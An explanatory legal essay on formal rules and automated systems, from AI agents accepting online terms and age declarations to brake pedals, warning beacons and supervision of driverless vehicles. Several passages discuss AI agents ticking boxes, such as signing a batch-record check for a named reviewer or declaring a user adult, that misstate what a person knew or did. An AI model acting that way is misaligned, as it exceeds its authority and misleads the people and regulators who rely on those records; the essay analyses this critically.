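The decision fits UETA's view of an electronic agent as its user's tool, but the judges ruled only on access, not on whether an agent can accept terms. The ruling also depended on where the software ran. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, explains that the assistant worked through a browser on the user's own computer, whereas agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. A court might treat a click from one of those servers differently.

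The law firm Shumaker points out that other statutes depend on what a person "knows" or "intends", so courts may have to decide whose knowledge counts when an agent acts. A checkbox labeled "I have read" raises the same difficulty, because the agent may have processed every word of the terms while its user knows nothing about them.

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Suppose a shop's terms ban AI agents, and an agent ticks the box to accept them. If the tick binds the user, she has promised not to use an agent and broken that promise with the same click. The shop may have a good reason for the ban, but having an agent accept the terms is a poor way to tell her about it.

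### Is the user bound by whatever the agent accepts?

One view is that the user should answer for everything her agent accepts. She chose it, gave it access to her account and benefits from its work, while the shop can't see her instructions. If she could disown its decisions, she could keep the good bargains and cancel the rest. Jodie Kelley, who heads a payments industry trade association, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that many existing principles, including authorization, consent and liability, "apply in the agentic context", as the Center for Data Innovation quotes her.

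The opposing view is that people can consent only to what they know about. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* gives the example of a user who authorizes an agent to buy a replacement filter. Even if the purchase goes through, she may dispute whether she accepted an arbitration clause or a limit on the warranty. Her permission to buy doesn't obviously extend to every clause the seller attaches. A seller who expects only software to read the terms could also slip in a $300 fee for returns.

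Someone who ticks a box without reading the terms at least knows that they exist and that she is taking a chance on them. A user who asks her agent to compare budgeting tools may not know that it signed her up for a free trial. Those who would hold the user responsible can reply that people often accept clauses they haven't read, so if consent required awareness of each clause, most online contracts would fail, including those that people click on themselves. This is a good answer to a demand for full awareness, but the user in this example may not know that she accepted any terms.

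Kennedy (2000) explains in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* that nineteenth-century legal theorists based liability mainly on individual will. In his article, Fuller kept "private autonomy", a person's power to bind herself by choice, as the leading principle, but put it alongside protecting people who rely on a promise and preventing unjust gains. Kennedy thinks Fuller underplayed the conflicts among the three. When an AI agent ticks the box, autonomy and reliance plainly conflict, because the shop has relied on a tick that the user may never have chosen to make.

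A reasonable compromise would hold the user to the purchase and its ordinary terms if she authorized that kind of deal. An unusual and harsh clause would bind her only if she saw it or her instructions covered it. The shop could protect itself by sending her such a clause for approval, but if every shop did this for every clause, she would soon approve them all without reading, so these requests have to stay rare. She would still pay for some of her agent's mistakes, such as ordering 10 cartridges when she wanted one, because the shop has no way to know what she wanted. She might have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on the terms she accepted.

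### "I am 18 or older"

An age declaration mainly protects children, though it may also help a website show that it tried to keep them out. Under the electronic-agent laws, a court may treat the AI's tick as the user's own statement, but a statement that the user is an adult is still false if the user is 14.

If an adult has told her agent her date of birth, the agent's tick is true and misleads nobody. She loses nothing by missing the pause, because she already knows her age. The tick is misleading when the agent doesn't know the user's age and ticks the box just to continue the task, because the website then has a declaration that nobody really made.

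An age checkbox gives weak protection even when a child sees it, since she can lie with one click. But some children may turn back when they have to lie. If 50 out of 1,000 would (an invented figure), agents that tick the box automatically would remove the protection for those 50. A child might ask an agent for a video or a game and never learn that the site was meant for adults.

A careful agent could check a user's age more reliably than the checkbox does. It could ask the user's age if it doesn't know, and refuse to tick the box if she has just asked for help with eighth-grade homework. But a website can't easily tell whether an agent is this careful, so it can't rely much on the tick. Some websites also ask visitors to show that they are human, and that test loses its value if an agent can pass it for its user.

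### "Checked by Maria Lopez"

A drug factory's batch record lists details such as the weight of each ingredient and the temperature at each stage. Suppose Maria Lopez has to check the record before the batch leaves the factory. Her check protects patients, who will never see her name in the box on that record.

If an agent ticks the box for Lopez, it misleads the quality manager, the government inspector and anyone else who relies on the record. A purchase that an agent makes with a user's permission is the user's own, but Lopez's permission can't make it true that she checked something. The tick may also hide the loss of a second opinion. If the same software filled in the record and misread a scale, it could easily accept its own mistake.

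The Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, is stricter than the laws on electronic commerce. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Unless it uses biometrics such as fingerprints, a signature needs at least two components, such as an ID code and a password.

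The company must also ensure that nobody but the owner can use one of those signatures unless at least two people work together. This safeguard makes sense if the other user is a colleague, who might refuse to sign for Lopez or report her for asking, but she can give her password to an agent without anyone's help. The rule is most naturally read as forbidding this, since the agent is not the signature's owner. The machine that typed Peterffy's orders apparently satisfied Nasdaq's keyboard rule, but an agent that types Lopez's password would not comply with even the letter of the signature rule.

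Part 11's signature requirements don't guarantee that Lopez reads the record before she signs, and they don't prevent her from using software to help. If a program compares 400 temperature readings with the permitted range and flags three, the record can list this as an automatic check, and Lopez can examine the three readings and sign only for that work. An inspector can then see that nobody looked at the other 397, and ask how the company tested the program.

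## Is obeying the words of a rule without its purpose a form of evasion?

Obeying only the words of a rule is a form of evasion if the harm that the rule-makers wanted to prevent can still happen and someone has deliberately avoided preventing it. If that harm can no longer happen, or something else prevents it equally well, a company that keeps a useless part has wasted money but hasn't evaded the rule. Courts apply a somewhat different test. They usually start with the rule's words, and US judges now have less reason to accept an agency's interpretation of them.

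### No vehicles in the park

The best-known argument about the words and purposes of rules comes from a 1957 lecture at Harvard, in which the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning", where a judge can simply apply it, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, where she also has to consider what the rule ought to achieve.

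Lon Fuller, the legal scholar who described the functions of formalities, disagreed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he argued that easy cases are easy only because people already know roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a working World War II truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal as a memorial.

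Fuller also imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. nods off sitting upright. Another man brings a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as written. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would fail in her duty to the law.

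In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) prefers Fuller's example of the passenger asleep in the station to his example of the truck, because a truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, while the passenger is certainly asleep. He also thinks the truck example undercuts Fuller's own theory of language, because it is puzzling only if people recognize the truck as a vehicle without first asking what the rule is for. Nobody would wonder whether a ban on vehicles applies to a bed of poppies planted as a memorial.

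In *Revisiting Hart v. Fuller*, Tamanaha (2008) saw a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. But agreeing that words have a plain meaning doesn't settle what to do when that meaning gives a bad result. Hart himself later accepted that a legal system could use purpose to decide which cases are clear.

In the car standards, "foot control" is clear, since a car without a pedal doesn't have one, but "driver" became unclear once there were driverless cars. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this risk "open texture". Even an exact word can become vague when something unforeseen turns up, as in his contemporary J.L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

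### Rules that cover too much and too little

A rule generalizes, so it fits its purpose imperfectly. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16, which keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Read literally, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

A rule that covers too much leads to features nobody uses, such as a gear display in a driverless car. Loopholes appear when a rule covers too little, so that an operator can obey its words and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

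Schauer observes that an official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who turns away the bear, because the second adds a prohibition that nobody wrote. But he is discussing police officers and judges, so his point gives less support to a car maker that excuses its own driverless car from the pedal rule. The car maker is more like a diner who decides that the sign doesn't apply to her dog, since both may be right but both benefit from the exemption.

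### In defense of following the words

The first argument in defense of literal compliance is that people can fairly be held to a rule only if they could find out beforehand what it required. Anyone can look up the words of a safety standard, but its purpose may be scattered across decades of agency documents or may never have been written down.

The defense also relies on the premise that purposes are often disputed. Fuller mentioned two for the park rule, and they lead to different rulings on a silent electric car. Nasdaq may have required typing to protect its terminals or to have a person check orders, and Peterffy's machine served only the first purpose. A trader who tried to follow the rule's purpose could easily have picked the wrong one.

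The argument also assumes that rule-makers can amend a rule that requires something pointless. They can hear objections and change the text for everyone, as NHTSA is trying to do with the brake pedal. If officials could set the words aside whenever they thought best, they would gain a power that the rule-makers may not have meant to give them. Schauer therefore argues for sometimes accepting a bad result so that judges, bureaucrats or police officers can't rewrite a rule to suit their own, perhaps mistaken, ideas.

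If these arguments are right, someone who does what the words require has met their legal duty, and any remaining fault lies with the rule. But the argument from notice is weak when a company has studied a rule's purpose in order to design around it. Some purposes are also beyond serious dispute. And amendment can be slow: airlines needed exemptions from the "No Smoking" switch requirement for almost 30 years. Until it is amended, a rule that covers too much mostly costs companies money, but one that covers too little can lead to people getting hurt.

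### Companies that design around the words

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001) defines "creative compliance" as meeting the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. A company that does this can claim that its actions were perfectly legal, unlike someone who hides cash in a suitcase.

One of her examples concerns national insurance, a British payroll charge. Some financial firms avoided it by paying large bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognized exchange, so firms began paying in fine wine. No recognized exchange traded it, but employees could still sell it immediately for cash.

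Another example is the "orphan subsidiary". Under a 1985 British law, a parent company had to include another company's debts in its group accounts if it owned more than half of that company's equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent and its bank could each take half the shares and appoint half the directors, but give the parent's directors two votes each and the bank's directors one. If each appointed two directors, the parent would have four of the six votes, enough to win every decision, while the debts stayed out of its accounts.

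Parliament replaced this definition in 1989 with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded by setting up equal joint ventures and claiming that neither partner had control. Amending the law therefore doesn't always solve the problem, and McBarnet concludes that companies and their advisers also have to stop treating the law as material to work on.

Such designs can contribute to serious harm. A banking lawyer interviewed for *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) said that if the law is inconvenient to a deal's economics, "the lawyer must get round it". McBarnet argues that many of the complex products behind the financial crisis existed largely to avoid rules on how much capital banks must hold. Prosecutors pursued executives of the energy company Enron for fraud, but McBarnet found in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*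 (2006) that the government's enforcement strategy had not directly addressed creative compliance.

Defenders of the letter can reply with a case that McBarnet herself describes. In 1981, British authorities won a prosecution against directors who had counted another company as part of their group in its accounts before the takeover was complete. The directors argued that they effectively controlled the company and that including it gave a true picture. After the case, the government stressed that companies had to follow the specific definitions strictly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries could then argue that the law required them to leave the subsidiaries' debts out. An authority that punishes people for following a rule's substance has little ground to object to literal compliance. But this doesn't excuse a parent company that set up its subsidiary to hide debts.

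Paying bonuses in wine let employers escape the charge, whereas a robotaxi with an unused brake pedal still has to stop within the required distance. The two cases are more alike if a company keeps the pedal mainly to avoid needing an exemption, which would come with a fleet limit and other conditions. But the law applies these restrictions to vehicles that depart from the standards, not to automated driving in general, so it is debatable whether the company has escaped anything the rule-makers meant to impose on it.

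### Procedures that come to stand for compliance

Companies can also lose sight of a rule's purpose without trying to defeat it. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarizes a 1992 article by Lauren Edelman on US civil rights law. Congress banned discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin but didn't clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the law required and how to measure their compliance.

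Many organizations adopted grievance procedures and policies against harassment. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, find that such procedures became symbols of compliance within organizations and then influenced what judges regarded as compliance. A judge who accepts this symbol may treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without checking how well it works.

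Creative compliance works best when rules are precise, because a company then knows exactly what to design around, whereas symbolic compliance arises from vague rules. A law that requires "human oversight" of software could easily lead to symbolic compliance. If every bank responds by adding a signature box, regulators may come to see the box as what the law requires.

Employers can reply that a vague law forces them to invent procedures, and that some of these work. An employee who has somewhere to take a complaint is usually better off than one who doesn't. This is a good reason to have a procedure, but it doesn't justify treating the procedure as proof of compliance. Suppose two employers have the same written policy and each receives 40 justified complaints. If one resolves 35 and the other resolves two, a judge who reads only the policy can't tell them apart.

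### When courts look past the form

Tax law has a doctrine, called "substance over form", for arrangements that fit the words of a law but not its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a woman whose company held valuable shares. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within days to receive them as part of a corporate "reorganization", which the law taxed more lightly. The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant, because the new company did no business except to pass on the shares.

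British judges took a similar approach in the 1980s. In the *Ramsay* case, a taxpayer had created an artificial loss through a circle of loans and sales that canceled each other out. The judges noted that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". McBarnet found that tax planners treated these remarks as instructions. They spread later schemes over a longer time and recorded a business purpose in the minutes.

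Critics of the British approach objected that it made the law uncertain, gave officials too much power and could penalize people for deals that had seemed legal when they made them. The tax authority was wary too, and made inspectors get central clearance before relying on *Ramsay* because it didn't want to risk the doctrine in a weak case. Supporters can reply that someone who sets up an arrangement only to fit a rule's words has little reason to be surprised when a court looks past it. This reply is strongest when a court limits the doctrine to such arrangements. Because the doctrine grew up in tax law, a court might not extend it to rules about car parts.

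### Three cars with a brake pedal

Three imaginary robotaxis show where these views differ. All three stop within the required distance when their software applies the brakes. The first has a working brake pedal that a passenger can reach. The second has the same pedal behind a locked panel, and only depot staff have the key. The maker of the third fitted a pedal, certified the car, and removed the pedal before the first ride.

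| View | Pedal within reach | Pedal behind a locked panel | Pedal removed after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words count | Complies | Probably complies | Fails, because the law bars the maker from disabling required equipment |
| The purpose is to stop within a set distance | Served | Served | Served |
| The purpose is also to let someone on board stop the car | Served | Not served | Not served |
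| Creative compliance is evasion | No evasion | Depends on why the maker locked it | Evasion, if the maker added the pedal only for the certificate |
| Substance counts over form | Complies | Doubtful | Fails |

The locked pedal is the hardest case. By the removal test, it protects passengers no better than having no pedal, though a technician with the key could still use it to move a stranded car. The maker's reason for covering the pedal also matters. If passengers kept hitting it by accident, the panel is a safety measure. If the maker wanted a cabin without a pedal but didn't want to accept the limits of an exemption, the panel looks more like the orphan subsidiary.

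Someone who reads the rule literally can judge the third car more harshly than someone who cares only about the rule's purpose. If only the stopping distance matters, removing the pedal did no harm, and the only objection left is that the maker may have misled the regulator. A literal reader objects to the removal itself. The pedal also resembles the short-lived company in *Gregory*, which existed only long enough to meet a condition.

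### Can one company argue both ways?

A carmaker that installs a pedal nobody will press follows the wording of the rule without serving its purpose. If it instead leaves the pedal out because the car has no driver, it is relying on the rule's purpose to justify departing from the wording, a possibility that NHTSA is examining in the Cybercab's case.

A maker might omit the gear display because it would help nobody, and put the brake pedal behind a locked panel because the clause requiring a foot control doesn't mention reach. The first argument relies on the rule's purpose and the second on its wording. Each may be reasonable alone, but if purpose matters, the maker should explain what the locked pedal is for, and if only the wording matters, it should probably install the display.

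A company can appeal to both a rule's words and its purpose consistently if it has a principle for choosing between them. Hart's distinction suggests following the words where they are clear and turning to the purpose where they are not. NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google roughly fits this principle, because the agency let software count as the "driver" but insisted on the foot control. Zoox went further and put the purpose ahead of fairly clear words. NHTSA has sometimes done so too, as in its 1999 letter about a hybrid car's transmission.

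A regulator can check whether a company applies its principle even when that costs money. Arguing from a rule's purpose helped Zoox on mirrors and wipers but would have hurt it on the windshield glass. A manufacturer that certifies a car declares that it meets every applicable standard at once, so it should be able to give one coherent account of why, unlike a lawyer in court, who may offer two incompatible arguments and hope that one succeeds.

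### How US courts read a regulation

US courts have sometimes let purpose or justice override plain words. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), which Schauer discusses, a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had killed, though even the majority agreed that the law on wills, read literally, gave him the property. The US Supreme Court held in 1868 that a ban on obstructing the mail didn't cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier. In 1892 it let a church hire a pastor from abroad despite a law against paying the passage of foreign labor. Zipursky argues in *Practical Positivism Versus Practical Perfectionism* that both conservative and progressive judges still read the law as what they think it ought to be.

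In a dispute over a safety standard, a judge also has to decide how much weight to give the agency's reading. Courts used to accept an agency's interpretation of its own regulation unless it was plainly wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this deference but narrowed it. A judge must first try to interpret the regulation herself, using its text, structure, history and purpose. She may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, official and based on its expertise, and must reflect its considered judgment rather than a position it took just to win the lawsuit.

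In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice, dating from 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still leave some choices to the agency. *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but its reasoning gives critics an argument against deference to agencies' readings of regulations too.

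The two decisions would matter for different parts of a dispute over a driverless car. *Kisor* applies to the wording of the standards. The foot control clause is so clear that NHTSA would hardly need deference to enforce it. The words "in view of the driver" are less clear, and a company could argue that the agency's interpretation has changed, since its letter to Google doesn't fit the definition of a driver in its regulations.

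A company might build on Zoox's point that federal law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance, and argue that Congress never let NHTSA require a particular part such as a pedal. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would interpret the statute without deferring to the agency. She might still reject the argument, because NHTSA has required specific parts for decades and requiring a part can also serve performance.

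Narrower deference also makes it harder for an agency to fix an outdated rule by reinterpreting it. If NHTSA reversed the position in its letter to Google and announced that an electronic command counts as a "foot control", and someone with the right to sue challenged this, a judge would probably follow the rule's plain wording.

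## What can rule-makers require instead?

Rule-makers can count the software as the driver, accept another device that does the required feature's job, make a named company responsible for the machine, or set a standard for how well the machine performs. Any of these can remove the reason for keeping a feature nobody uses, but it can also drop some protection the old rule gave, often to people outside the machine.

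### Counting the software as the driver

NHTSA could hardly reinterpret its own rule to count an electronic command as a "foot control", but a legislature can settle such a question by passing a law, as Arizona has for traffic law. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, an automated driving system "is considered the driver or operator" while it is engaged. The law also deems the system to "satisfy electronically all physical acts required by a driver or operator", according to the full text in FindLaw's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*. Michigan legislators used nearly the same words in bills that Robohub, a robotics site, analyzed.

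This works well when the driver's action protects people by making the car do something. If a traffic law requires the driver to signal before a turn, software that switches on the turn signal gives a cyclist behind the car the warning she needs. The car doesn't need a signal lever, even though the law was written for a driver.

Other acts protect people only if someone physically performs them. After a crash, drivers usually have to give their names and help anyone who is hurt. Software can call an ambulance and display the company's phone number, but it can't press a cloth against a wound. Florida legislators dealt with this by drafting a bill that exempted driverless vehicles from certain duties, such as providing information and aid after an accident, according to the Florida Senate. An exemption is more honest than pretending the software has helped, but an injured cyclist on an empty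 road gets no first aid either way. A legislature could make up for part of the loss by requiring the vehicle to call for help at once and connect the cyclist to a trained person.

Florida's legal fiction also has an exception. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* deems the system to be the operator "unless the context otherwise requires". A judge could use that phrase to reject a nonsensical claim of electronic compliance, though a company can't be sure beforehand when a judge would do so.

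The driving test is easier to overlook. Arizona exempts the software from its licensing requirements, while a bill before the New York State Senate would consider the software already licensed. No examiner watches the software drive under either approach. Arizona instead asks for a written statement that, among other things, the vehicle can obey the traffic laws. This is much like self-certification, and it protects people only as well as the company's own testing does.

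### Warning triangles for a truck without a driver

When a truck breaks down on a US highway, federal rules require its driver to switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices in front of and behind the truck. The driver can use three reflective triangles or six flares. If a curve or the crest of a hill within 500 feet would hide the truck, she has to place a device where approaching drivers will see it in time.

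A driverless truck could satisfy the clause on equipment by carrying three triangles in a box. The box would be a vestigial feature, since nobody on board could set the triangles out, and carrying it would not satisfy the clause on placement. If federal rule-makers copied Arizona's wording, the software might count as having placed the triangles "electronically" even with no triangles on the road behind the truck.

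Waymo and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, proposed flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab as a functional equivalent. They asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, for an industry-wide exemption. The agency refused in December 2024. In its notice of refusal, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the agency examined two studies that the companies had submitted.

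Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track, half by day and half at night. The drivers came upon a truck stopped in their lane, on the shoulder, or on the shoulder just past a curve. They generally preferred the beacons, but eight out of ten who said which device better signaled a stopped truck chose the triangles. Past the curve in daylight, all 12 drivers detected and recognized the truck in the triangle runs, compared with 9 of 12 in the beacon runs.

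FMCSA called this result significantly worse, but the test had only 24 drivers. If the two devices were equally good and three drivers were going to miss the truck anyway, all three would be in the beacon runs about 11% of the time. So the test doesn't prove that beacons are worse on curves. But the companies had to show that beacons were likely to be at least as safe, and a test this small can't show that either.

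Aurora had parked a truck beside an interstate in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, a slightly larger share responded to the beacons than to the triangles. But the beacons drew a smaller share than the triangles in five of the eight combinations of daylight or darkness and road shape, and Aurora tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total.

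Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers may have slowed down or moved over because they saw the truck itself, so it isn't clear how much either triangles or beacons contributed. That makes it hard to judge whether a beacon is functionally equivalent, because it would have to match the effect of the triangles. Overdrive's *FMCSA sued over warning-device exemption denial* quotes the agency as writing that the responsibility to answer these questions "finally and definitively" belongs with FMCSA, the only authority that still requires the devices.

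The strongest reason to expect triangles to do better than beacons on curves is that drivers can see them sooner. Suppose a bend hides the truck and its beacons until an approaching car is 300 feet away. At 65 mph, the driver has about three seconds before she reaches the truck. A triangle 500 feet behind the truck could come into view when she is 800 feet from the truck, giving her more than eight seconds. A brighter beacon wouldn't help, because the hill or trees beside the bend would block it too.

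Beacons have some advantages over triangles. Software can switch them on within seconds, while a person may take up to ten minutes to set out triangles. The wind can't blow beacons over, and nobody has to walk along a highway in the dark to place them. FMCSA gave this last point little weight in 2024 because the companies were asking about trucks with no driver to protect. But a company that had to set out triangles would need to keep someone in the cab to do it, and that person would face the danger.

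### From refusal to permission

Aurora challenged the refusal as arbitrary in a federal appeals court, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking’s triangle-shaped problem goes to court*. In October 2025, FMCSA gave the company a three-month waiver, which it later renewed. Other companies could join by certifying that they met the conditions. The terms in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) answer several of the agency's earlier objections.

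| Objection in 2024 | Condition in the 2025 waiver |
|---|---|
| The companies described the beacons too loosely | Amber lights at least 100 inches above the ground, with a set brightness and positions on the cab |
| An electrical failure could disable them | Two or more power sources |
| Nobody had shown that the software would switch them on in time | Activation as soon as possible, and within ten minutes |
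| Unknown companies would use them on unknown fleets | Each company notifies FMCSA, then reports its mileage, its beacon use and any malfunctions |
| Drivers might not see them around a curve | Trucks stay mainly on interstate highways, but no condition deals with stops near a curve |
| A tall trailer might hide them | No condition on trailer height |

Aurora reported on the first three months when it applied for a longer exemption. Its 34 trucks had traveled more than 500,000 miles, with the beacons on for nearly 10 hours in total. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the company knew of no malfunctions and no collisions while its trucks were stopped with the beacons on.

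This is useful evidence that the lights turn on, but very little evidence about whether they prevent crashes. Ten hours without a crash is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one crash every three or four hours. Companies would need about 3,000 hours without a crash to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Collecting them would take 75 years at Aurora's initial pace, though a fleet 100 times as large could collect them in nine months. Aurora expects to have thousands of trucks within five years, so better evidence could arrive before the exemption ends if someone also collects comparable figures for trucks with triangles.

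FMCSA granted the five-year exemption in October 2026. Cruz (2026) reported in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* that the beacons must now come on within five minutes. Companies must also file annual reports and tell the agency within five days about certain accidents that happen when the beacons are on or should be. A truckers' association objected that the evidence still didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. Other groups again raised concerns about curves, hills and trailers.

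The agency concluded that the earlier studies and test data, together with the new conditions, ensured at least equal safety. Aurora had resubmitted two studies from 2022 that FMCSA found inadequate in 2024, so the decision seems to rest mainly on tighter specifications and closer monitoring, and much less on new evidence about what other drivers see. Monitoring can still correct a mistake if the reports contain the right details. The waiver called for the type of road where the beacons came on, but not the distance to the nearest curve, which would help settle the dispute.

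### A driverless car that nobody could ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found nobody at the wheel. Newsday reported that they didn't write a ticket because their citation books had no box for a robot.

Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that, according to a police sergeant, state law allowed officers to cite only human drivers for moving violations. That rule normally makes sense because it tickets the person who broke the law, even if someone else owns the car, but it leaves officers with no one to cite when no person was driving. Treating the software as the driver wouldn't solve this by itself, because software has no money to pay a fine and no license to lose.

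California had already passed a law to deal with this, but it didn't take effect until 2026. It lets police report a driverless car's moving violations to the state's motor vehicle department, as Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* described. The officer issues a notice of noncompliance to the company instead of a ticket to a driver. The department also issues the permits these companies need, so it has more power over them than a traffic court would.

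A notice can do more good than a ticket if the department uses it well. A ticket may make one human driver more careful, while a correction to Waymo's software can change how every car in the fleet handles that turn. But police see only a few of the violations. Suppose 2,000 cars each make one illegal U-turn a month, and an officer notices one in 500. The department receives four notices and may think the problem is rare. To find the other 1,996, it would have to require the company to search its driving records for the same maneuver.

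Arizona has a deeming law, but whoever signs the written statement about the vehicle can receive the traffic citation, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. Other drafters name a driver other than the software. A Georgia bill named the vehicle's manufacturer as the sole driver, as Robohub (2017) explained, and a US model act in the files of the Montana Legislature gives that role to an "automated driving provider".

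Rules are more likely to prevent repeat violations if they hold whoever can change the software responsible. The car's manufacturer is easy to identify, but it may be the wrong party. If Waymo installs its software in a car that Jaguar built, Jaguar can't change that software to prevent another illegal U-turn.

### Naming a company or a supervisor

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to match responsibility to control. Before a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, the government has to authorize it, and an "authorized self-driving entity" has to take responsibility for how it drives. That entity is normally the company that made the vehicle or developed its software. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but still has duties such as keeping it insured. If a journey needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator has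 to oversee it.

The act also makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold what they need, and managers can be personally liable. This addresses a weakness of any system that relies on a company's own statements, because the people who sign them can be punished if they are false. Much of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027.

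A 2021 German law requires a human "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside and to approve a maneuver that the software proposes when the vehicle can't continue by itself, such as crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. She doesn't steer or constantly watch the road, and the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without her.

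This keeps a human who can change what happens, but she can become a nominal human if she supervises too many vehicles. Suppose she looks after 50 cars, each needing three minutes of her time once every 100 hours. On an ordinary day she gets one request every two hours and can study each one. If a power failure then knocks out the traffic lights and 20 cars ask for help at once, the last car waits almost an hour. By then she may be approving whatever the software suggests. A rule-maker can limit this risk by setting a maximum waiting time that the company must meet even on its worst days, while leaving the company to decide how many supervisors to hire.

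Naming someone settles who must answer for a crash, but it prevents crashes only if the prospect of fines, lawsuits or a lost permit changes what the company does beforehand. A company can treat small fines as a cost of business. A new company with little money may risk damage it could never pay for, which is one reason to require insurance. If an official names a supervisor who can't alter the software, the supervisor may be blamed for its mistakes, like the operators in Elish's examples.

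### Setting a standard for the driving

Rule-makers can also regulate the driving itself. United Nations Regulation No. 157, from 2020, does this for systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations can use it to approve cars. The US is not among these countries and instead lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

One of its tests concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if, at the moment the other car enters its lane, the time left before impact is greater than

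v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the time gap that a car needs if it brakes steadily at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay before the brakes take hold. If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster, the limit is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds, which means a gap of about 12 meters. It must avoid a crash if the other car cuts in 20 meters ahead, but the formula doesn't demand this at 8 meters. The rule also assumes that the other car holds its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

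The test measures the brakes as well as the recognition and decisions that a human driver used to supply. But it covers only one situation, so a system that handles cut-ins perfectly may still fail to recognize a person lying on the road.

NHTSA has no such standard for driving yet. It has begun developing what it calls national competency standards through the three-year consortium, and its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* presents them as the first that could meet US law's strict requirement that standards be objective. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reported that the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy also includes plans for federal safety standards. None of these standards binds car makers yet.

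The demand for objectivity makes the job harder. A US maker certifies its own cars, so it has to be able to test them and know whether they passed. The cut-in formula meets that demand. A requirement to drive as well as a careful and competent person, roughly the British act's aim, covers far more situations, but an official has to judge whether a car meets it.

### When performance rules fail

In his 2017 article "The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation", Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the case for performance rules was still largely theoretical, with little research on how they work in practice. Performance rules depend on a regulator being able to measure the result it cares about. That is easy when the result is a stopping distance, but much harder when it is a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

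Rule-makers could require that automated cars kill people no more often than human drivers do, but compliance would be hard to prove. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year could cover that distance in under two years. But the public would bear the risk before the regulator had the result, and the company would probably have updated the software many times by then. Trading firms' loss limits are easier to check, because software can add up losses as they occur.

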